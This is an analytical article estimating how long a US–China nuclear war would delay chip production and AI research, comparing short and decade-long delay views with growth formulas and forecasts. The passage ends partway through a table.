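# How a nuclear war between the United States and China would affect technological progress and AI research

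## What AI research runs on and what counts as a delay

A nuclear war between the United States and China would very likely slow progress in computing and artificial intelligence. The two countries lead AI research, and the war would probably reach Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Estimates of how long the slowdown would last range from a few years to more than a decade.

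The question is hard partly because such a war has no precedent. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, struck a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither city had an industry that the rest of the world depended on. AI research also changes quickly, and the work that a war would interrupt in 2026 differs a good deal from the work of 2024. No study has modelled every step from the nuclear strikes to the years of progress lost. Analysts have to draw on other cases, and the growth rates they use all come from peacetime.

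### The inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of AI progress. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and researchers measure it in chips or operations. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. This progress depends on a great deal of hardware and a fairly small number of people.

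AI hardware begins in a fab, a factory that makes computer chips. Fabs depend on specialised machines, pure gases and steady power, and other plants must add fast memory and package the chips before they are of much use for AI. This supply chain came under some strain in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported that April in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that gas prices in Asia had risen by about 70% and that the Gulf's helium, around a third of world supply, could not get out. It still expected chip production to continue, because electricity cost the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC less than 3% of its revenue, so a fab could outbid almost any other customer for power. That reasoning applies poorly to a nuclear war, which may shut down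 the grid and leave no power to buy.

Finished chips go into data centres, which together draw more electricity than the fabs do. Data centres are also targets. Iranian strikes hit Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf and disrupted Amazon's service.

A laboratory that loses its chips loses compute for experiments as well as for its next big training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between compute for training models, for experiments, and for running existing models as research assistants. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A laboratory with a surviving model but few surviving chips could therefore keep using that model, but it would be a long time before it could develop better ones at the old pace.

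Researchers and engineers choose the experiments and keep the machines working. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model. AI research also needs money. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to pass $1 trillion a year soon, funded mostly by large technology companies' cash flows and the bond market. If bond markets closed after a war, construction would stop even in places that no warhead had hit.

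AI research also depends on stored knowledge: papers, code, data and trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

These inputs differ in how easily people can copy them, and much of the dispute about delay depends on that difference. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, contrasts compute, which is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain, with algorithms and know-how, which governments struggle to contain. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in many countries soon have copies. Companies keep the weights of closed models on their own servers, so whether those models survived a war would depend on where the backups are.

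Nobody can copy a fab or a power station in this way. Economists call these physical capital, which here means plants, machines, data centres, power stations and grids. Human capital is people's skills and knowledge, which a country loses when those people die, scatter or stop working in their field. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down, such as an engineer's sense of why one batch of wafers failed and the next did not. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly, mostly between people who work side by side.

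Some inputs to AI research can substitute for others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some that only human researchers can do and others that copies of an AI model running on compute can also do. If research works this way, surviving chips make up for some of the lost researchers, until the human-only tasks limit overall progress.

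### The size of the war

The inputs a war would destroy depend on how far it escalated. In a theatre exchange, the two sides use nuclear weapons only against forces and bases in and around the western Pacific. A limited homeland exchange also hits some military sites or a few cities in the United States or China. In a general exchange, the two sides use hundreds of warheads and hit many cities in both countries. Strategists also distinguish counterforce attacks, which aim at an enemy's weapons and forces, from countervalue attacks, which aim at its cities and industry.

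These categories come from military planning and only loosely match how an attack would affect the AI industry. A theatre exchange could stop chip production in Taiwan for years without destroying any data centre in Virginia. A counterforce strike on a base near a large city could kill engineers who were not targets.

### Three ways to count the lost time

A milestone is a stated level of AI capability. The delay is the time between the date on which AI would have reached the milestone without the war and the date on which it reaches it after the war:

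delay = (date reached with the war) − (date reached without it)

People use "delay" more loosely than this. Some mean the time the world would need to regain its pre-war stock of compute. Others mean the time until somebody could again run models as good as the best pre-war ones. Still others have a later milestone in mind, such as fully automated AI research, in which AI systems do all the research without people. For the same war, these three delays can differ greatly in length.

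Suppose a war destroys 90% of the world's AI chips and causes a two-year outage, in which advanced chip production stops or nearly stops. Suppose also that algorithms do not improve during the outage, and that the chip stock and algorithms then return to their old growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year for the chip stock and use a threefold yearly gain for algorithms, meaning that the same capability needs a third as much compute each year. "Effective compute", the product of the two, therefore grows about tenfold a year.

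- **The stock of compute.** After two years the world still has a tenth of its old chips. Tenfold growth at 3.3-fold a year takes 1.9 years, so the stock is back 3.9 years after the war.
- **The best models.** If one copy of the weights survives near a working data centre, the answer may be a few weeks. If every copy is gone, a laboratory has to train the model again. It needs its old level of effective compute, which returns one year after the outage, or three years after the war.
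- **Fully automated research.** Suppose this needs 100 times the effective compute that existed on the eve of the war. Without the war, the world gets there in two years. With it, the world starts from a tenth, needs a thousandfold increase and arrives five years after the war. The delay is three years.

So the same damage causes a delay of nearly four years, a few weeks or three years, depending on what one counts. Of the three-year delay, two years come from the outage and one from the burnt chips. That one year is at the low end of a rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold gap in compute with one to two years. If the fabs had kept working at full pace, new deliveries would have replaced the lost chips in about half a year, because at these growth rates a single year adds more than twice as much compute as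 already exists.

The assumption that growth returns to its old rate on the day the outage ends is doubtful, because it requires the machines, the engineers and the investors to all come back at once.

### A setback or slower growth

The example describes a one-time setback, after which progress resumes at its earlier rate, so every later milestone is delayed by the same amount. With a lasting fall in the growth rate, the delay grows with each later milestone. The table keeps the damage from the example and adds a case in which effective compute afterwards takes two years to grow tenfold, instead of one.

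| Effective compute the milestone needs, relative to the eve of the war | Reached without the war | Reached after a one-time setback | Reached if growth also stays at half its old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | year 2 | year 5 (delay of 3 years) | year 8 (delay of 6 years) |
| 10,000 times | year 4 | year 7 (delay of 3 years) | year 12 (delay of 8 years) |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from steadily rising compute, since some innovations help mainly at large scale. If so, by slowing the addition of chips, the war would also slow improvement in algorithms.

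But a country with a modest stock of surviving chips might not need to wait for the fabs if AI progress could accelerate through software alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the better systems improve it further, and progress continues without more physical inputs. It gives roughly even odds that such a loop would produce accelerating progress.

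Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure how close AI is to that point. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they say the figure has been rising. The calculation depends on several guessed quantities, but as of September 2026 it gives little reason to think that software alone could sustain research through a long chip outage.

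### Where AI stands in late 2026

Any delay is measured against the path AI was on before the war. By late 2026, AI systems do a large share of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI also said that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

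People still steer the work of AI agents. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed over six months needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported newer OpenAI figures from November, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

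It is less certain how much all this speeds up progress. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

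Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the assessment as a sign that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Tests of original research suggest slower progress. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Both findings can be right, since running experiments quickly and coming up with good new ideas are different skills, but they imply very different dates for fully automated research.

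The size of the delay depends partly on when fully automated research would have arrived without the war. If it was due in 2028, the delay would depend mostly on the length of the outage, but if it was due in 2045, the growth rate after rebuilding would matter far more. Anthropic lists a sudden loss of compute or electricity among the shocks that could stall progress, though it does not think a stall is likely.

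These facts have led to three views of the delay. The first is that the world would lose a few years, because knowledge would survive and surviving countries could replace hardware. The second is that it would lose a decade or more, because fabs, skilled people and the economy that supports them would take that long to recover. The third is that the damage matters less than whether governments then put their remaining resources into AI or forbid it. The disagreement is over five points: how large the war would be, how fast plants and power could return, how much would be lost with the people killed, whether the wider economy would survive, and how well anyone can forecast this.

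## The view that the delay would last a few years

The case for a short delay starts with how quickly the industry adds new chips. The total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that pace, the industry could replace a lot of destroyed chips within a year, as long as it kept running.

The fullest version of the argument is a 2026 quantitative model of how far the destruction of AI compute would set back the United States and China. It was built to test a proposal that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In the model, even extensive attacks on compute alone would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. Because it covers only chips and the plants that make them, it gives a separate figure for that part of the damage. It is not a model of nuclear war, and it leaves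 out fallout, blackouts and the deaths of engineers.

### How the compute-loss model works

The model starts from a capability target, expressed as the effective compute needed to train a system that reaches it. Its two targets come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the AI 2027 scenario. One is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do all AI research without people and choose experiments as well as the best human researcher. The other is artificial superintelligence, which outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional.

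The next input is a forecast of how much compute each country will have. The figures for world growth come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects growth from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and measures all chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Data on large computing clusters then show how each country's compute is divided among sites. The model starts China's share at about 14% of the world total and lowers it to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will have partly closed the routes by which Nvidia chips reach China.

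In the AI Futures Model, a project uses compute to run experiments and to run AI systems that write the code and increasingly choose what to try. The model thus includes the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. A loss of chips would therefore shrink training runs and slow the search for better methods, but it would not erase the methods that researchers have already found.

Finally, the model removes some of the compute, recalculates the path to each target and compares the dates. The scenarios differ in the share of compute lost, whether chip production also stops, whether losses continue after the first attack, and whether the government gives the surviving compute to a single project.

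### What the model found

Losing 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute barely delayed the milestones, because each year's chip deliveries exceeded the previous year's and soon made up for the loss.

The peak delay from losing chip production was nearly ten times as long. Most of the compute that a distant milestone needs has not been made yet. If the stock triples each year, 96% of the compute for a milestone three years away is still to come, but only 24% for a milestone three months away. A halt in production therefore does much more harm early on than once the chips are in data centres.

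When a country lost both its existing chips and its supply of new ones, the peak delay was not much longer than when it lost production alone. But losing production still mattered closer to the milestone, because a country without its installed chips depends on new ones again. The effect was much larger when the loss was sustained, with 90% of existing compute disappearing at the start and 90% of all new compute disappearing every month after that. A country could suffer a similar loss without continued fighting if it could still obtain chips but couldn't power most of them.

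The delay was shorter when the attack came late. No scenario with an attack in the last year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years. By then AI systems are doing the research, and in the model their algorithms improve so quickly that a shortage of chips cannot slow progress for long.

### Pooling the surviving chips

The model also includes a remedy in which the government gives the leading AI company 90% of the surviving compute and of all compute built later. The company stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly eliminated the delay from losing both chips and chip production. When only production was damaged, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

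A delay of only a few years is more plausible than it first seems, because the world's AI chips are spread across many companies and uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, social media recommendation systems and much else.

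A rough calculation takes OpenAI as the leading project and assumes that it spends 37% of its compute on customers, the model's figure for the leading laboratory. That leaves OpenAI with 6% to 9% of the world's compute for research. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72%. If the United States lost 90% of its compute and gave OpenAI 90% of what remained, the company would have about 6.5% of the pre-war world total for research, about what it had before. If the United States lost 50%, OpenAI would have 32%, more than three times its old amount.

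Pooling chips would give only a one-time gain, though, and that gain may soon shrink. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A government that took over the remaining chips at that point would gain little. The surviving chips would also be a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon designs in scattered data centres, so a government could not quickly turn them into one large training cluster.

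### Why lost chips cost so little time

The central result does not need a simulation. Suppose the world's stock of compute grows at a steady rate g, so that it multiplies by e^(gt) in t years, and count the stock on the eve of the war as 1. A milestone that lay m years ahead needs a stock of e^(gm). The war destroys a share f of the chips but leaves production on its old schedule. Deliveries over the next t years then come to e^(gt) − 1, and adding the surviving 1 − f gives

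stock after t years = e^(gt) − f

The world reaches the milestone when this equals e^(gm). Solving for t and subtracting the m years that it would have taken anyway gives

delay = (1/g) ln(1 + f e^(−gm))

If compute triples each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. A loss of 90% of the chips then delays a milestone that was due on the day of the war (m = 0) by about 7 months, and a milestone that was a year away by about 3 months. The delay is shorter for later milestones because the lost chips are a smaller share of the compute they require. The longest possible delay is (ln 2)/g, the time in which the stock normally doubles, and it would occur if every chip were destroyed on the day the milestone was due.

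Computing capacity is now growing somewhat more slowly than threefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, total capacity soon grows at about the same rate. With g = ln 2.5, or about 0.92, the two delays become 8 months and 4 months, and the ceiling is 9 months.

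The delay also depends on which country loses its chips. By Epoch AI's count, China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, so losing every chip in China would delay a worldwide milestone by little more than a month. If both countries lost 90% of their compute, the world would lose about 74%, and the delay would be at most 7 months. These figures are for the world as a whole, and a Chinese laboratory that had lost all its chips would be delayed longer.

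The estimate of a few years depends mostly on the assumption that chip deliveries keep growing on their pre-war schedule. The last column of the table drops this assumption. It shows a case in which the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year until the war, 90% of it is lost, and the industry then delivers chips at a constant rate equal to its pre-war pace.

| When the milestone was due | Delay if compute triples each year | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold each year | Delay if deliveries stay at their pre-war pace |
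|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the war | 7 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| One year later | 3 months | 4 months | 19 months |
| Two years later | 1 month | 2 months | 4.7 years |

If deliveries keep growing, the war barely delays the more distant milestones. If deliveries stay flat, the delay is longer for more distant milestones, and within a few years it exceeds the range the optimists have in mind, even though no fab has closed.

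Growth may slow in peacetime too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI Futures Project's earlier estimates, estimates that the world's AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year and forecasts that this will drop to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. If growth were steady at 1.25-fold a year, losing 90% of the chips would delay a milestone due on the day of the loss by 2.9 years and one due a year later by 2.4 years. These delays are about four times as long as the same loss would cause today. The argument for a short delay is therefore weaker if the present boom ends before the war.

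### How much depends on software

The formula includes only chips. Better algorithms could shorten the delay by getting more out of the chips that survive, but the delay could be longer if a lack of compute slows research.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is a useful check because it links compute to algorithms in a different way. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. In its equations, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. When compute grows steadily, the growth rates of algorithms and the time horizon eventually become proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability.

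They then applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years late. The forecast assumes no chips are destroyed, but these delays are several times as long as the formula gives for losing 90% of them. A war that permanently lowered the growth rate would cause delays closer to these than to the few months the formula gives.

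The evidence for the link is decent but limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so that only the compute differed, not the algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute similarly in both families across about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top, and they do not call the result decisive. They also assume there is no software feedback loop, whereas the compute-loss model relies on one. The two models therefore predict different outcomes for a long shortage. Their predictions would differ much less for a single loss followed by normal growth, because in both models the old algorithms survive and compute soon returns to its earlier path.

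Another objection is that better algorithms may be worth less to a country with few chips. In the compute-loss model, an improvement that halves the compute needed for a task does so at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt this. An earlier estimate had put the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but the paper's experiments and published results at small scale accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the required performance rose. The paper estimates by extrapolation that 88% of the gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale.

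This matters less if compute is lost only once. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenth of today's compute is what the world had about two and a half years ago, and algorithms could still do whatever they did at that scale. The problem would be more serious if compute stayed low for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so capability eventually stops growing after compute does. But they point out that researchers may have developed algorithms of this kind because they had more compute every year. Researchers short of chips might look for different ones.

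It is also unclear how far extra labour can make up for missing experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from data on AI companies and got opposite results from two versions of its model. In the baseline version, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so more researchers, human or artificial, can compensate for scarce compute. In the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, and extra labour achieves little without more chips. The first result better supports the optimists' view, but AI researchers also run on chips, so a country that has lost 90% of its compute has also lost much of its capacity to run them.

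These doubts matter most for the three-year limit for late attacks, which depends on the feedback loop taking off. In the AI Futures Project's own simulations, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but sometimes the loop stalls and needs more compute to finish. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of AI fully automating coding, which leaves a 40% chance of a slower path even without a war. On a slower path, chips matter for longer. A revision in mid-2026 added the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which made the fast outcomes less likely. A laboratory with a tenth of its chips would have to wait even longer for each training run. A slower path is also more likely if, as Cunningham and colleagues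 estimate, AI progress does not yet raise research productivity enough to sustain acceleration.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In 2025, changes to the modelling moved its median date for fully automated coding by three to five years, about as long as the estimated delay. The compute-loss model compares two runs that share the same guesses, so some of the errors should cancel. But an error in how strongly algorithms depend on compute would not cancel, because the two runs have different amounts of compute.

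### From lost chips to a nuclear war

The discussion so far covers a country that loses chips, and perhaps chip production, but otherwise keeps functioning. The one-to-five-year estimate assumes that researchers are alive and working, that someone pays for the rebuilding, that the surviving chips have power, and that the government wants to continue the AI race.

The assumption about researchers has the least support in the model, which has no term for losing them. When Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to their equations, algorithmic progress depends on growth in both compute and the research workforce, and their simple result holds only if the two slow down together. A sudden fall in the number of researchers would add a delay that supplying more chips would not remove.

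Funding for AI data centres is uncertain even in peacetime. In 2026 AI capital spending was heading for almost 1% of gross world product, by Epoch AI's estimate, and was consuming most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026. In the compute-loss model, investors and insurers would shy away from data centres that an enemy had shown it could destroy, but the government would pay whatever it took to stay on schedule. A government might do that for an industry it considered worth a war. But after losing several cities it would have more urgent uses for the money, and the flat deliveries in the table would then be a favourable outcome.

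A chip without electricity counts as lost for as long as the blackout lasts, so f could be 0.9 even if most data centres were still standing, and the delay would run until the grid came back. A government's will to race is harder to quantify. The model's author applies the result only to states that keep developing AI despite the damage, and a government that stopped after the war could cause a delay of any length.

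The number of these assumptions that hold depends on the size of the exchange. In a theatre exchange, the data centres, laboratories and grids of both homelands would still be working. The main loss would be chip production in Taiwan, which is close to the model's case where production stops but installed chips are unaffected. The result can hold there, and a delay of one to five years is a reasonable estimate if investment recovers and the chip outage does not last much longer than in the model. The delay would be nearer five years if the war came while the milestone was still years off. Pooling chips could shorten it, since nearly all of them would survive.

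An estimate of a few years might also fit a limited nuclear exchange that hit both countries' homelands, but only if the strikes spared the main power grids and the cities where most AI researchers live. Strikes on a few remote military sites could meet that condition. Strikes on even two or three large cities might not, and the estimate would then leave out some of the most important losses.

In a general exchange, all four assumptions would fail. The countries that still had working data centres would hold perhaps a fifth of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's figures, and would have lost their main suppliers of new chips. For that war, one to five years is best read as a minimum, because it is the time needed to replace the hardware if the people, money and power to do so had all survived.

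## The view that the delay would last a decade or more

People who expect a long delay doubt that chipmaking would restart on close to its old schedule. They consider the loss of data centres minor compared with the loss of Taiwan's fabs and the engineers who know how to run them, both of which could be lost within days. Few people who hold this view have given numerical estimates for a nuclear war. One paper from 2023 did, but the longest estimate of a chip outage comes from a discussion about Taiwan alone.

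### A forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2043. They meant AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They wrote the paper for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They listed ten things that all had to happen, gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

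One of the ten was that no war "derails" the work. Their figure for nuclear war is a product of two numbers:

10% (a great-power nuclear war by 2043) × 70% (the war is severe enough to push AGI past 2043) = 7%

They based the 10% on widely differing forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a great-power war by 2043 at 45% and of a third world war by 2050 at 23%. They gave these forecasts little weight because the forecasters had no money at stake. They put more trust in a tournament in which Sanders had taken part, where the median forecast from about 30 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) was a 2% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. They treated that as a lower bound, because a smaller nuclear war could also delay AI, and then "split the difference".

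The estimate is a compromise between forecasts of different events. A great-power war does not have to be nuclear, and a nuclear war could wreck the chip industry without killing 800 million people. The 10% also covers wars with Russia, so it is not an estimate for a war between the United States and China.

They gave no derivation for the 70%, but they listed ways a war could hurt the industry. It could destroy plants and trade routes, wipe out demand for chips, pull engineers into the army, divert compute to the war effort and scare off investors. They assumed only a 25% chance of a serious delay from a war between Russia and NATO that grew out of the fighting in Ukraine, so the estimate depends heavily on which war they had in mind. They were also less worried about nuclear war than about other severe wars. They put the chance of any severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan,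 and the chance that such a war would make AGI miss the date at about 75%.

None of these figures is an estimate of how long the delay would last. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, so a delay of two or three years might be enough to miss the date. They came closest to estimating the delay's length in a second forecast, for 2100, where they allowed that a war could halt AGI development for decades and still leave time to finish it.

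The 2023 paper also advised anyone who expected AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of the odds of derailment. Many forecasters now expect AGI about that soon. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that the AI Futures Project's model, with one forecaster's median settings, predicts automated coding in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. If AGI was due in 2034, a war would have to delay it by nine years to push it past 2043. The 2023 paper does not argue that a nuclear war would probably cause that long a delay.

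The wider forecast's probability of 0.4% now looks much too low. Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, and its standard is demanding, since it also requires cheap and capable robots. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought early AI was unlikely to greatly speed up the development of better AI, and AI agents now do much of the research work at the leading laboratories. They gave a 46% chance to a massive expansion of chip and power production, and the stock of AI compute has since grown very quickly. The war estimate is still worth reading as a record of how two well-informed people reasoned in 2023, but it offers little support for a delay of any particular length.

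### Fifteen years without Taiwan

Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad estimated the length of the delay in their introduction to *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 ChinaTalk discussion. If war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, they expected world chip production to fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. They thought replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars.

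Breckenfeld similarly thought that the chip industry would fall at least a decade behind if Taiwan suddenly had no electricity. Companies would start building fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea, which would take a few years at best. The new fabs would then have to reach a good yield, meaning that a high enough share of the chips on each wafer work. TSMC gets high yields from processes that other companies struggle with, and it guards its methods closely. If its engineers were unavailable, the people running the new fabs would have to rediscover much of what those engineers knew. Breckenfeld considered the factories easier to replace than the workforce, which he said would take a generation to retrain.

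Khan added that opening plants abroad does not move TSMC's knowledge there. An engineer sent to Arizona to fix a problem spends two days travelling and arrives jet-lagged, and a video call is a poor substitute. Suppliers' engineers matter too, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, keeps teams next to TSMC's fabs.

On this argument, a captured fab is worth little more than a ruined one. Defense Priorities, a think tank, argued in 2022 that China could not keep the fabs running without foreign machines and materials and would struggle to keep the engineers. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, also said an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable.

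The argument about engineers is stronger than the 15-year figure, for which Schneider and Prasad gave no calculation. A fall in chip output to early-2000s levels is also hard to square with Taiwan's share of the market. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a study by Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) for the research organisation RAND, put that share at 41% of high-end logic chips, 35% of simpler ones, and over 90% of the most advanced chips, which AI needs. Losing Taiwan would therefore be a disaster for AI, but more than half of the world's logic chip production would remain. Total output could fall to early-2000s levels only if fabs elsewhere stopped too, either because they lacked Taiwanese materials or because the war had reached them.

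The estimate is also four years old. One reader of *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* commented that the slowdown should be milder than it looked in 2022, because TSMC's Arizona fab is now operating and the United States has worked to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. That seems right, although the improvement may be modest. According to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors*, new plants abroad could soften a disruption, but replacing Taiwan's chips would be nearly impossible even over several years.

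### Why another estimate is only 20 months

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also cites a report estimating that other firms would need about 20 months to catch up with TSMC, a ninth of the ChinaTalk figure. The post does not give the report's assumptions, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork, but the two estimates seem to measure different things.

Catching up with TSMC could mean learning to make equally advanced chips or making as many of them. Yadav and Reason, who studied how Taiwan might protect its chip industry, cite a 2022 estimate that the United States trailed Taiwan by one or two chip generations, if not more. A healthy company with its staff and suppliers intact might close a one-generation gap in 20 months. Matching TSMC's volume takes longer, because a new fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International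 Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). A 20-month estimate can therefore hardly include replacing Taiwan's fabs.

Martin and colleagues estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough fabs to replace Taiwan's lost chip output, but warned that this rested on optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and labour. In the same report, they wrote that creating a workforce to run a fab might take a generation. The delay is closer to two to five years if experienced engineers are available to run the new plants, which may otherwise stand half idle for years.

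The estimates vary so widely mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what survives. The 20-month estimate is plausible if TSMC's rivals keep their plants, people and suppliers. The estimate of two to five years also requires money and machines for a great deal of construction. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade follows if the know-how is lost, and the 15-year estimate seems to require that production outside Taiwan collapse too.

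None of these estimates is for a nuclear war. Martin and colleagues drew on a tabletop exercise in which American officials and industry representatives responded to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, and the rules excluded military action. Taiwan's output fell to zero in one scenario because China cut off most of the island's fuel. Even without military action, the players thought holding out would probably cause an economic depression.

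Two other considerations suggest a shorter delay for AI than for the chip industry as a whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that AI developers would have to outbid Apple and other rich customers for the remaining capacity. AI companies now have far more to spend, so they are better placed to do that if they still have the money after the war. Developers could also fall back on older chips. Yadav and Reason suggest that training a leading model on them might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much. At a growth rate of threefold a year, that would set developers back two to three years, which is serious but far less than a decade.

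### Adding an outage to the formula

The formula for lost chips assumed that deliveries never stop. Suppose that they stop for R years and then resume exactly where they left off. Every later date then moves back by R, and the delay becomes

delay = R + (1/g) ln(1 + f e^(−gm))

As before, g is the pre-war growth rate, f the share of chips destroyed and m the years to the milestone without the war.

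The pessimists also expect growth to be slower after the outage. Suppose that output restarts at its pre-war rate but then grows at a lower rate, h. In the first s years after the restart, the industry makes (g/h)(e^(hs) − 1) units of compute, where one unit is the whole pre-war stock. The world reaches the milestone when this output plus the surviving 1 − f equals e^(gm). Solving for s, adding the outage and subtracting m gives

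delay = R − m + (1/h) ln(1 + (h/g)(e^(gm) − 1 + f))

If h equals g, this reduces to the previous formula.

Suppose compute was tripling each year before the war and the milestone was three years away, so reaching it requires 27 times the pre-war stock of compute. The war destroys 90% of the chips and stops production for five years, the top of the range that Martin and colleagues give for replacing Taiwan's capacity. Output then grows by about 42% a year, doubling roughly every two years. Since a tenth of the old stock survives, the industry has to make 26.9 times the pre-war stock, which takes about 6.5 years. The world reaches the milestone 11.5 years after the war instead of three, a delay of about 8.5 years.

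If every chip had survived, the 8.5-year delay would be only about a month shorter. Five of those years come from the outage and most of the rest from slow growth afterwards. The pessimists can therefore accept the optimists' result about lost chips and still disagree with them about the delay.

The next table varies the outage and the recovery but keeps everything else in the example. Most figures are rounded to the nearest half-year.

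| Length of the outage | Delay if growth returns to its old rate | Delay if output grows 42% a year | Delay if output also restarts at half its pre-war rate |
|---|---|---|---|
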